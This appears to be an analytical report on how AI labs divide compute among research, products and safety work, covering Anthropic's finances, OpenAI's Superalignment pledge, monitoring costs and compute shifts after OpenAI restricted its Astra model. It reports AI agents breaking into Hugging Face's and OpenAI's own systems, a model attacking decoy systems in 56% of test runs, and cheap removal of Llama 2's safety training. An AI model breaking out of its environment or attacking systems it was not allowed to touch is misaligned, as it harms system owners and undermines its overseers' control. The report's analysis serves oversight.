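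Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much revenue a lab gives up by keeping chips for research. In the first half of 2026, the company took in about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. It also said that demand consistently exceeded its compute. If the customers it couldn't serve would have paid as much as the others, each dollar's worth of chips it kept for research cost $6.80 in lost sales, before any reseller fees. The same calculation for a year earlier gives $1.14.

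The true cost is probably lower than $6.80, because a company short of chips will try to turn away its least profitable business first. But the cost must have risen a lot, and Anthropic still increased the share of compute going to research and internal use from about half to about two-thirds.

Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. Efficiency may be part of the explanation. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and more efficient operation. More efficient operation lets the same chips serve more customers, so sales can grow faster than serving costs. Tom's Hardware points out that the chip shortage also held serving costs down, since Anthropic couldn't spend money serving customers it had no chips for. The company presumably also expected its research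 to pay for itself, since customers tend to move to whichever lab has the better model.

A hypothetical lab with made-up numbers illustrates the choice between research and products over two years. In the first year, investors pay $2 billion for the lab to rent 100,000 GPUs at $20,000 each. Each GPU that serves customers brings in $50,000 a year, and there are more customers than the lab can serve. In the second year, the lab spends all its first-year revenue on renting GPUs at the same price, and uses the same number as before to serve customers. The example leaves out salaries and other costs.

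| | Product-heavy plan | Research-heavy plan |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: GPUs serving customers | 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Year 1: GPUs for research | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Year 1: sales | $3.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Year 2: GPUs the lab can rent | 175,000 | 100,000 |
| Year 2: GPUs serving customers | 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Year 2: GPUs for research | 105,000 | 60,000 |
| Research over both years, in GPU-years | 135,000 | 120,000 |

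A GPU used for research in the first year costs the lab $50,000 in sales, enough to rent two and a half GPUs in the second year. The product-heavy lab does half as much research in the first year but more over the two years combined. A research director who cared only about the total might therefore ask the company to put more chips into products at the start.

The result changes if early research improves the product. The research-heavy lab would match its rival's second-year sales if its better model brought in $87,500 per serving GPU, 75% more than before. If the product-heavy lab's neglected model lost customers and brought in only $30,000 per GPU, the research-heavy lab would need $52,500 per GPU to match it.

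The result also depends on whether a lab can buy more chips at short notice. Suppose every GPU beyond the first 100,000 costs twice as much in the second year. The product-heavy lab can then rent only 137,500 GPUs, which leaves 67,500 for research. Its two-year research total falls to 97,500 GPU-years, well below the research-heavy lab's 120,000. Selling products now to pay for research later works only if the lab can get chips later at a tolerable price.

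*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that the company swung back to an operating loss. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute secured through short-term commitments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It said this capacity cost significantly more than what it buys under multi-year contracts. The $5 billion was about half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill.

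Revenue per dollar of compute, including both research and serving, rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near future, so its research teams may be competing with customers for chips that cost more than the company had planned.

The two-year example undervalues research that pays off slowly. A project that would produce a breakthrough in five years only costs money within two, and it looks worse the more each serving GPU can earn. Investors who want quick returns might push a lab further away from such research. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that will limit its shareholders' power to do this. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust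 whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. These arrangements leave its leaders freer to favour research, although they still need revenue or new investment to pay for chips.

### Two projects that lost their compute

Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, an AI researcher who had left to start his own company. His projects included Gemini, Google's main family of models. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute allocation in favour of another project. Soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. This account comes from *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

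At $2 per GPU-hour, a typical price for an H100 in 2024, $2.7 billion would have rented about 150,000 of them for a year. Google was willing to spend that much on getting Shazeer, and then let some of his team's chips go to another project. The other project may have been better. But researchers whose results depend on compute value their allocation almost as they value their salary, and one who loses chips may take his ideas to a competitor. A manager who compares two projects on their merits can easily overlook that risk.

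The sequence of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cut contributed to Shazeer's departure. The report doesn't give the size of the cut or his reasons for leaving, and OpenAI could have attracted him in other ways.

OpenAI shut down video generation and concentrated on its GPT models, even though Sora, its video model, was impressive and had attracted a lot of attention. Brockman defended the decision in public, telling Kantrowitz that the company's top two applications were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for its user. He said OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for those two, so it had no room for many others.

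Sora was also at a disadvantage because OpenAI builds its Sora models very differently from its GPT models. Brockman called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree". OpenAI's coding, speech and personal assistance products share one underlying GPT model, so an improvement to that model can help all of them, while improvements to Sora helped only what was built on Sora. OpenAI kept image generation because it was very popular in ChatGPT and was built on the GPT architecture, so it didn't require a second line of research.

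A GPU used for GPT research could benefit many more products than one used for Sora. This seems a reasonable argument for a company that doesn't have enough compute for every project, although Brockman admitted that OpenAI could miss something by concentrating on text models. OpenAI also continued part of the Sora research for use in robotics, so the project still used some compute.

It is unclear how much compute the decision freed. Epoch AI estimates that training an earlier version, Sora Turbo, took between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, a range that runs from a tenth of the lowest estimate for GPT-4o to twice the highest. Training was also only part of the compute Sora used, since OpenAI had to run the model to generate users' videos.

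Shazeer's team lost compute to another project at the same company, while Sora lost it because executives changed which products the company would offer. Under OpenAI's procedure, the heads of research would settle a dispute like Shazeer's. The decision about Sora had to come from higher up because it affected both research and products.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips and use them for their own models. Companies that own large numbers of chips must also supply cloud customers and their own older businesses, such as search, office software and advertising.

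Google has a formal process for allocating compute, but co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it to move chips to projects he thinks are important. Researchers at its headquarters are bitterly divided over which projects deserve compute. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until he became its chairman in August 2026, has expressed frustration that long-term research gets too little. These accounts come from people who spoke anonymously to the Wall Street Journal.

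Google may be no more chaotic than OpenAI. Executives who describe their own company's procedure in an interview tend to make it sound orderly, and employees who speak anonymously to a reporter often have a grievance. Brockman's remarks about intense conversations suggest that OpenAI has similar fights. Still, the reports show that a formal process may not decide the cases that matter most to a founder.

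Google also sells compute to Anthropic, a competitor of its own lab, Google DeepMind. Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and owes that minimum regardless of use. Google can't simply return the chips to DeepMind if Hassabis's researchers have a promising idea. Renting to Anthropic brings Google guaranteed income for years, while the amount and timing of income from long-term research are unknown. Google may still use the rental income to buy more chips, as the product-heavy lab does in the example, which could later benefit its own researchers.

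Microsoft's position is more complicated because its biggest cloud customers are also its suppliers or rivals. In 2024 it owned the data centres where OpenAI did its training, research and inference. It also licensed OpenAI's models and ran them for Copilot and for its own cloud customers. Anthropic will pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for compute between November 2026 and May 2033. So Microsoft has to divide capacity between its own products and two AI labs that both want more.

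When Microsoft rents GPUs to a lab, the lab decides whether to use them for research or to serve customers. Figures on how a cloud provider divides its chips between tenants are therefore of little use for estimating how much of the world's compute goes to research.

Meta owns and operates its own data centres. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, to ask to rent some of Meta's chips. Meta's leaders debated the request and decided against it for the time being, according to Hindustan Times. They may have thought the chips were worth more to Meta's own models than to a rival's, or not wanted to help a competitor at any price. Anthropic's offer isn't public, so how much money Meta turned down is unknown.

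Elon Musk's AI company made the opposite choice and sold computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic's coding product had become so popular that the company had frequent outages. In late March an Anthropic co-founder visited Musk's company to negotiate, and the two reached a deal in May. According to the prospectus of SpaceX, which includes the AI business now called SpaceXAI, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus and Colossus 2 data centres (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 at the same time.

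The arrangement has since grown. According to Anthropic's filing, the full rate is about $3.1 billion a month, and delivery of all the capacity is expected in December 2026. Every GPU that SpaceX keeps for Grok now has a known price, the rent Anthropic would have paid for it. SpaceX can also take back its capacity sooner than Google can. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side may cancel on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX could then use the chips for its own models.

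## Promises of compute for safety work

Safety research competes for GPUs with new models and paying customers, and it rarely brings in sales to justify its share. A lab that wants people to believe safety will still get enough chips can promise it a share in advance. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it committed 20% of the compute it had secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team leading that work. People still dispute whether OpenAI broke its promise, partly because the largest amount of compute it could have meant is forty times the smallest.

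### Why promise compute rather than words or staff

A lab that reserves GPUs for safety research gives up the sales those chips could have generated. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, that may have been as much as $6.80 for each dollar's worth of chips. At that rate, setting aside even 5% of compute may mean giving up a lot of money, so people reasonably take it more seriously than a statement that safety is a priority, which costs a company nothing.

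Labs also spend money on safety staff, but staff can leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person) and that only about 16 remained by that August (Fortune, 2024).

Reorganisations can also make safety work harder to track. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Senior people in other teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The work may have continued, but anyone tracking it by the size of the team would have needed a new measure.

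A lab can measure GPU use to the hour, and it doesn't lose GPUs to resignations as it does staff. But it can withdraw compute more quietly than it can dismiss researchers, who can talk to journalists. A manager can move a thousand GPUs to another project without anyone outside noticing. Promised compute also does much less for safety if the company doesn't keep the people who know how to use it.

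### What would make such a promise checkable

An outsider could check a lab's promise of compute only if the lab had specified which work counts as safety, what total the percentage applies to, when the compute will arrive, and who will look at the records.

Research into whether a model is deceiving its developers is safety work by almost anyone's definition. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify, because it also makes the chatbot easier to sell to a bank or a school. A lab might even count chips it gives to outside researchers. If it publishes its definition beforehand, it at least can't wait until the end of the year and pick the definition that gives the best number.

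The total that the percentage is taken from matters just as much. On Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024, 10% of all compute spending would have been $680 million, and 10% of research and development compute would have been $500 million. A promise measured in GPU-hours can also mislead, because an hour on an older A100 provides about a third of the 16-bit arithmetic of an hour on an H100. A lab that promised a fifth of its GPU-hours could supply them all on its oldest machines. It could also let other teams interrupt the safety team's jobs whenever they needed the chips, which would make long training experiments nearly impossible.

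A lab that promises an average over several years can provide most of the compute at the end. That delay harms safety research, because a team with no chips for three years can't go back and study the models released in the meantime.

An auditor could verify a promise by comparing the lab's own records of GPU use with a list of safety projects. A promise that passed all four tests might commit a lab to spending at least 10% of its research division's H100-equivalent hours on a published list of projects in every quarter of 2027, with an outside firm reporting the result. People could still argue about what belonged on the list, but they would know what the lab had to do and could tell within a few months whether it had done it.

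### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI called its new team Superalignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and the team was supposed to find methods that would still work on systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a senior researcher. In the announcement, OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", for use over the following four years.

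*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what followed, based on conversations with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra GPUs for projects that came up between budget meetings. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

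According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. A team is in a weak position to ask for more compute if it doesn't know how much it is owed in a given quarter.

Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive, but Sutskever never went back to work at the company, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had been there from the beginning. Both accounts may be right, and in both the team depended on Sutskever's standing with other executives. If OpenAI had set the compute aside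 in advance, it should have remained available to the team despite a dispute between the company's leaders.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

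Leike ran the team that lost the argument, so he wasn't neutral. But he complained under his own name, at a time when a clause in OpenAI's exit agreements meant departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced that clause and was changing the paperwork. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares. That makes their account harder to check, though it agrees with Leike's.

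That summer, OpenAI replied by letter to US senators who had asked whether it would honour the commitment. It wrote that the 20% had always been for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and that it was still honouring the commitment. Altman made the same point on X.

The original announcement gives this defence some support. OpenAI described the Superalignment team as its main bet in basic research on the problem, but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, it also introduced the team and the 20% in a single sentence, and a reader could easily conclude, as the team's members seem to have done, that the compute was for the team.

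The letter also broadened the purpose of the compute, from superintelligence alignment in 2023 to "AI safety" in 2024. Testing next month's model for dangerous answers is AI safety, but it may do nothing to help control a system far beyond human ability. OpenAI's priorities were shifting in the same direction. When Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman described an approach with much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical work for future ones. There are good arguments for that approach, but if ordinary testing counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet the commitment with work it needed to do anyway before releasing a product.

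OpenAI therefore has a stronger case about who was to receive the compute than about what it was for. It didn't give the senators a figure for how much compute it had used so far, so they couldn't tell whether it was keeping the commitment, however the commitment was defined.

### What the 20% was worth

OpenAI's promise was based on the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, and the company has grown much larger since. Many people missed this. The senators, for example, asked about "20 percent of its computing resources".

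Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge and its total tripled every year after that. The next table shows the promised compute as a share of the growing total under the three readings that Kahn's source mentioned. For the last reading, the table uses an assumed split of 1% of the 2023 base in each of the first three years and the remaining 17% in the fourth.

| Year of the pledge | Total compute | 20% of the 2023 base each year | 5% of the base each year | 1% for three years, then 17% |
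|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The 20% and 5% readings differ by a factor of four because GPUs keep working year after year. Suppose OpenAI's 2023 machines could do 100 units of computation a year. If OpenAI reserved a fifth of those machines for safety for four years, the safety researchers would get 20 units a year, or 80 in all. If it instead spread a fifth of one year's output over the four years, they would get 20 units in all. Someone who believed OpenAI had promised 20% of all the compute it would have during those years would expect 800 units, assuming the total came to 4,000.

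OpenAI's reported growth is close to the assumed growth. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a post by the company's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), gives its power capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity, or 40 megawatts, was equal to 6.7% of capacity in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. If capacity triples again in 2026, it will equal 0.7%.

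The share fell faster when measured by computing capacity instead of power. Computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, which would have brought the share to about 1.7% by the end of that year. The starting point is also uncertain. If OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and was already tripling its power capacity every year, it had only about 0.12 gigawatts in July of that year. A fifth of that is 23 megawatts, or 1.2% of its power capacity at the end of 2025.

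The word "secured" could also make the base larger, because a company has arguably secured a data centre when it signs the contract, even if the chips arrive two years later. OpenAI didn't give the amount in 2023, so under this reading, the promise could be considerably larger than the table suggests.

A 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman reported that the team actually got a share of 1 to 2%. The profile draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The team lasted about ten months. If OpenAI's compute tripled each year at a steady rate, it averaged about 1.6 times its July 2023 level over those months. The team should then have had an average of about 12% of the company's compute on the 20% reading, or about 3% on the 5% reading.

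So 1 to 2% was too little on either reading. It was also too little if the New Yorker's figure is a share of the 2023 base, because the team should then have had 20% or 5%, depending on the reading. OpenAI can still argue that other teams' work counts towards the promise, or that most of the compute was due in the last year, which ends in July 2027. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the announcement, which set a goal of solving the whole problem within four years.

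### Two more percentages from 2026

OpenAI focused more on safety after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that the company had shifted resources towards safety while it paused some training. Mark Chen told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that 5 to 10% of compute had moved to safety.

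Monitoring uses automated systems to watch what a model does and alert staff to suspicious activity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, with large differences between kinds of work. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. For Astra, a more powerful model, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

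The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total compute the monitoring covered. A spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost on to customers, because it came from internal research.

This 20% is not comparable to the 20% of 2023, and adding it to Chen's figure would not show that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute now goes to safety. For example, a hypothetical lab had 10,000 GPUs in 2023 and has 100,000 of the same kind today, with 70,000 for research and 30,000 for customers. Its monitoring covers inference that occupies 20,000 of the research GPUs.

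| What the lab announces | Base | GPUs for safety | Share of today's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the compute it had in 2023, every year | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Monitoring that costs 20% of the inference it covers | 20,000 | 4,000 | 4% |
| 5 to 10% of all compute moved to safety | 100,000 | 5,000–10,000 | 5–10% |
| 5 to 10% of research compute moved to safety | 70,000 | 3,500–7,000 | 3.5–7% |

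At this lab, moving 5% of all compute provides more GPUs than either 20% share. The ranking would change if monitoring covered more work. Monitoring 60,000 GPUs at the same 20% rate, for example, would require another 12,000. At that rate, monitoring can take at most a sixth of the lab's total, because it runs on top of the work it covers. If the lab monitored everything, about 83,000 GPUs would do the work and 17,000 would monitor it.

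The GPU counts in the third column can't simply be added together either, because they may overlap. If the lab moved 5,000 GPUs to safety and used 4,000 of those for monitoring, the total is 5,000. If the monitoring GPUs were separate, the total is 9,000. The amount of compute moved also doesn't show how much safety work has in total. A lab that moves 5% of its compute to safety might have started from 1% or 15%, and an outsider needs to know which before judging the result.

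Chen's figure suggests that OpenAI could still keep its old promise with a small share of its compute. If he meant 5 to 10% of all its compute, and capacity had not grown since the end of 2025, that was 95 to 190 megawatts. On the 5%-a-year reading, OpenAI had promised the equivalent of 40 megawatts for one year in total. It could supply that much compute in about five months at 95 megawatts, or in half the time at 190. On the more generous reading, it had promised 40 megawatts for four years, which would take 20 months at 95 megawatts or 10 months at 190. Newer chips would shorten all of these times.

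OpenAI could therefore technically meet the 2023 pledge before it expires, three years after disbanding the team that needed the compute. When a company's compute triples every year, it can wait until a promise tied to a fixed stock of chips takes only a very small share of its total.

### Does a share of compute measure safety effort?

Much useful safety work needs few GPUs. Security engineers who isolate dangerous experiments from the internet mostly need time and authority, as do people who investigate incidents or write the rules for releasing a model. Some technical research also needs little compute. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200, which showed developers how easily an open model's safeguards can be undone. A project like this barely counts when safety work is measured by its share of compute.

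Despite its small budget, the Superalignment team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small version of the problem people would face with a superintelligent system. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that good ideas matter more than GPUs, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Judging a team by its output can hide the damage from a small budget, because nobody can count the papers it would have written with more chips.

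Compute matters most for safety research on large models. A method that makes a small model honest may fail on one a hundred times larger, and researchers can only find out by training or running the larger one. If they must wait for spare GPUs, the company may release the model before they have finished. For this work, safety research's share of compute is a fair measure of whether the company lets it keep pace with other research.

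A lab can inflate that share by changing labels. Suppose it spends 8% of its research compute on safety and another 15% on teaching its models to follow instructions and behave well. It could call the second project safety work and announce 23% without reallocating any GPUs. This wouldn't clearly be a lie, because some training serves both safety and customers. OpenAI's list of alignment techniques includes training models to be more honest about their actions and abilities, and to stop exploiting weaknesses in the systems that score them. Both reduce the danger from a powerful model, and both also give customers a better product, such as a coding assistant that doesn't claim to have fixed a bug when it hasn't.

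Monitoring creates a different problem because it costs more when a lab runs more of its dangerous models. A lab that doubled its risky training would double its spending on monitoring and seem to care twice as much about safety. If its engineers then found a way to monitor just as well for half the price, its safety share would fall. Monitoring is a necessary cost of running such models, but if a budget combines it with research into better safety methods, readers can learn little about either from the total.

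Even if a lab labels its safety compute honestly, the safety share depends on how much compute the rest of the company uses. If a popular product doubles the lab's total compute and the safety team keeps the same GPUs, the team's share halves, even though its researchers can do the same work as before. Research compute is therefore a better base than total compute. It excludes most of the growth from customer use, and it compares safety research with the work that makes models more capable.

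The share of compute a lab gives to safety work can reveal neglect earlier than its results can. Some would rather judge a lab by results, such as whether its models deceive users less often or its agents stay inside their test environments, and these are what everyone wants in the end. But a lab may have good results because its models are not yet capable of serious harm, and for the most severe risks the decisive result would come too late to be useful. A lab that calls a problem urgent and then gives it 1% of its research compute should explain why, whatever research it publishes. The difference between 8% and 12% is much less informative, because it could easily come from differences in which work is labeled as safety.

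A safety team's priority in using GPUs can matter as much as its share of them. When OpenAI was moving its research to more secure systems in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work first. A safety team with 5% of the GPUs and priority access to them may achieve more than one with 10% that has to stop whenever a product launch needs chips. Scheduling records would show this difference in access, which a percentage of compute leaves out.

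### A third of research budgets, and what labs disclose

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his co-authors proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety. This target grows with the budget, so it avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's pledge.

A third of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 would have been about $1.7 billion, much more than the Superalignment pledge. On the generous reading, the pledge was for 40 megawatts, enough to run about 27,600 H100s, which would have cost roughly $480 million a year to rent at $2 an hour. Chen's upper figure, 10% of total compute, is also well below a third. If research still takes 74% of OpenAI's compute, as Epoch AI estimated for 2024, that is about 14% of research compute, on top of whatever safety already had.

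A budget includes salaries, though, so a third of the money doesn't mean a third of the GPUs. For example, a hypothetical lab that spends $6 billion a year on research compute and $3 billion on research staff and other costs would have to spend $3 billion on safety. It could meet that target by spending $2 billion on people and $1 billion on compute, which is a sixth of its research compute. This flexibility is useful because some of the best safety work needs few chips.

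It is unclear whether a lab could spend this much well, because safety researchers are scarce. A company that suddenly had to find $3 billion of safety work would be strongly tempted to relabel existing work as safety work, so a precise definition matters more as the target rises. The one-third figure also rests on a judgement about how serious the risks are rather than on a calculation, and someone who thinks the risks are small will see no reason to accept it.

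No frontier lab appears to publish a regular figure for safety's share of its compute, so outsiders can't tell how far each one is from a third. Anthropic's prospectus gives far more detail about compute than its rivals have, but safety research presumably falls within its broad cost line for research and development. According to The Next Web, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in August 2026 when it argued that it didn't need to slow down. A report like that can describe how a company assesses danger without disclosing the size of its safety budget. At Google and Meta, which also run AI for search and advertising, outsiders can hardly separate the research budget from everything else.

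Labs have reason to keep compute figures private, because competitors could use them to work out how large the next model will be. A percentage reveals much less. If a lab announced that 9% of its research compute went to safety last quarter, rivals couldn't tell from that figure how many chips it had.

If OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned, investors will be able to sue them over false statements in their filings. Stating a share of compute for safety work in a filing would therefore carry more legal risk than stating it in a blog post. The companies would have to define safety work carefully enough for their lawyers to approve the figure, and keep records to support it.

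## What happens to compute when a lab restricts its strongest model

A lab that restricts work on its newest model because it thinks developing it at full speed is too dangerous still has the chips. In August 2026, OpenAI put strict limits on Astra, then its strongest unreleased model. Within a week, GPUs equal to about half of Astra's earlier allocation had in effect moved to training other models. No other lab seems to have published comparable figures, so OpenAI's figures for that week are the main public evidence on whether such limits slow AI development.

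### Why freed chips rarely stay idle

Substitution occurs when a lab moves compute from a restricted use to another one, so its total compute use hardly falls. Labs have strong reasons to do this because they have usually committed to paying for their GPUs and have more projects than those GPUs can run. A team that loses permission to train one model will usually have another experiment ready.

Suppose a rule stops a lab from using 1,000 GPUs on its strongest model. If the GPUs go idle, the lab does less research and its next model takes longer. If researchers use them on a slightly weaker model instead, they do as much research as before. Many of their findings will still help with the stronger model, because labs routinely try ideas on small models first. In that case, the rule mostly redirects development. If the lab uses the GPUs to serve customers, research slows, but the extra revenue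 can pay for more GPUs later.

A restriction can still be useful when nearly all the compute moves elsewhere. Astra was good at hacking, so OpenAI restricted it to keep it inside secure systems, and the limits could do that even if every GPU stayed busy. The shift in compute is a bigger problem for people who want restrictions to allow more time for safety research, regulation or international agreements.

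### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. It temporarily shut down the container service that provides isolated software environments for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which contains the allocation figures, says the period of reduced compute includes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment.

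On August 7, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. From that day on, researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments, and OpenAI paused any internal work on it that didn't meet the new requirements.

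OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it continued smaller-scale training and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on August 28, three weeks after the new limits. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

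OpenAI did slow down in one sense, because the large run and the release both came later than planned. Using the chips for other work doesn't recover those weeks. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and the allocation figures show how much training continued.

### What the Astra figures imply

In the week after August 7, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell "a further 59.2 percent", according to OpenAI. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

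OpenAI's text doesn't give Astra's share of the total, but these three numbers are enough to work it out. Call the earlier allocation to Astra-class models A and the allocation to all other models B. The gain elsewhere was 85% of Astra's loss:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B was therefore about 2.93 times A, so Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total (1 ÷ 3.93). In the table, the total before the new limits is 100.

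| | Before August 7 | The following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +17.2% |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3% |

The result doesn't depend much on the rounding of "about 85 percent". If the true offset was 80%, Astra had 27% of the earlier allocation and the total fell 3.2%. If it was 90%, Astra had 24% and the total fell 1.4%.

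This is a very small fall in total compute for such a large cut to the company's most advanced model. However, the figures come from OpenAI's own measurements and cover only one week at that company. They include only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI chose to analyse, so they leave out pre-training and serving customers. They also count the GPUs allocated to teams rather than the operations those GPUs performed. A team moving to an unfamiliar secure environment might hold GPUs for days before its code worked, in which case the amount of research fell by more than 2.3%.

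The starting point is also unusual, because the July shutdown had already reduced training sharply. If Astra had lost half its GPUs by August 7, for example, the further fall would have left it with only about a fifth of its original allocation. Some of the increase for other models may have been a recovery from July. Teams were still adapting to the restored container service, and their GPU use might have risen that week even without new limits on Astra. OpenAI says only that the pattern is "consistent with substitution" and matches anecdotes from researchers who found other uses for their compute. Substitution probably happened on a large scale, but 85% could overstate it.

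### Where the GPUs may have gone

OpenAI doesn't say which models got the GPUs or what researchers did with them. Some of the work may have been safer than what it replaced, and could have used part of the 5 to 10% of compute that Mark Chen said had moved to safety.

Some of the compute Astra lost had probably been used for safety testing rather than for making it more capable. Most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning between July 20 and August 6, measured by GPU allocation, tested safety and security improvements. If that was also true in the last week before the new limits, other Astra work took up less than 12.8 of the 25.5 points in the table. Astra then lost 15.1 points, so more than 2 of them must have come from safety testing. Some of these tests may have finished, but safety testing on Astra may also have given way to capability research on other models.

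The other models weren't necessarily harmless either. OpenAI models other than Astra carried out the Hugging Face attack. In a later test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoy systems nearby that they weren't supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its production safeguards, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Sol is less capable than Astra and could probably do less damage, and by August it was training under tighter controls. Still, moving GPUs from Astra to Sol would give more compute to a model that broke rules more often in OpenAI's own test.

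Some of the training may have been for products, since labs use reinforcement learning to improve the models they sell. GPUs that moved to serving ChatGPT users would no longer appear in the figures. The measured workloads lost a net 2.3 points at most, so a large shift from reinforcement learning to serving customers is unlikely.

How much the limits slowed research depends on the value of an hour of training on another model. Researchers had chosen to use those GPUs for Astra, so they presumably thought other models were a worse use. The next table applies invented values for that hour to the allocations above.

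| Value of a GPU-hour on another model, compared with Astra | Fall in useful research |
|---|---|
| The same | 2% |
| Half | 14% |
| A quarter | 27% |
| Nothing | 59% |

OpenAI would find this value hard to estimate even with all its internal records, because the benefit of an experiment may appear only in a later model. A single week is also too short for a good estimate, because researchers can easily fill it with experiments they had already planned. After three months, they might run out of good ideas that don't need Astra, but they might also get better at working without it.

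OpenAI concludes that "compute remains valuable and flexible" when a company introduces new controls, and that debates about the pace of AI should consider what the affected compute is used for next. One week of data is weak evidence for a general rule, but the conclusion is plausible because labs have many other uses for their GPUs.

### Anthropic's delay

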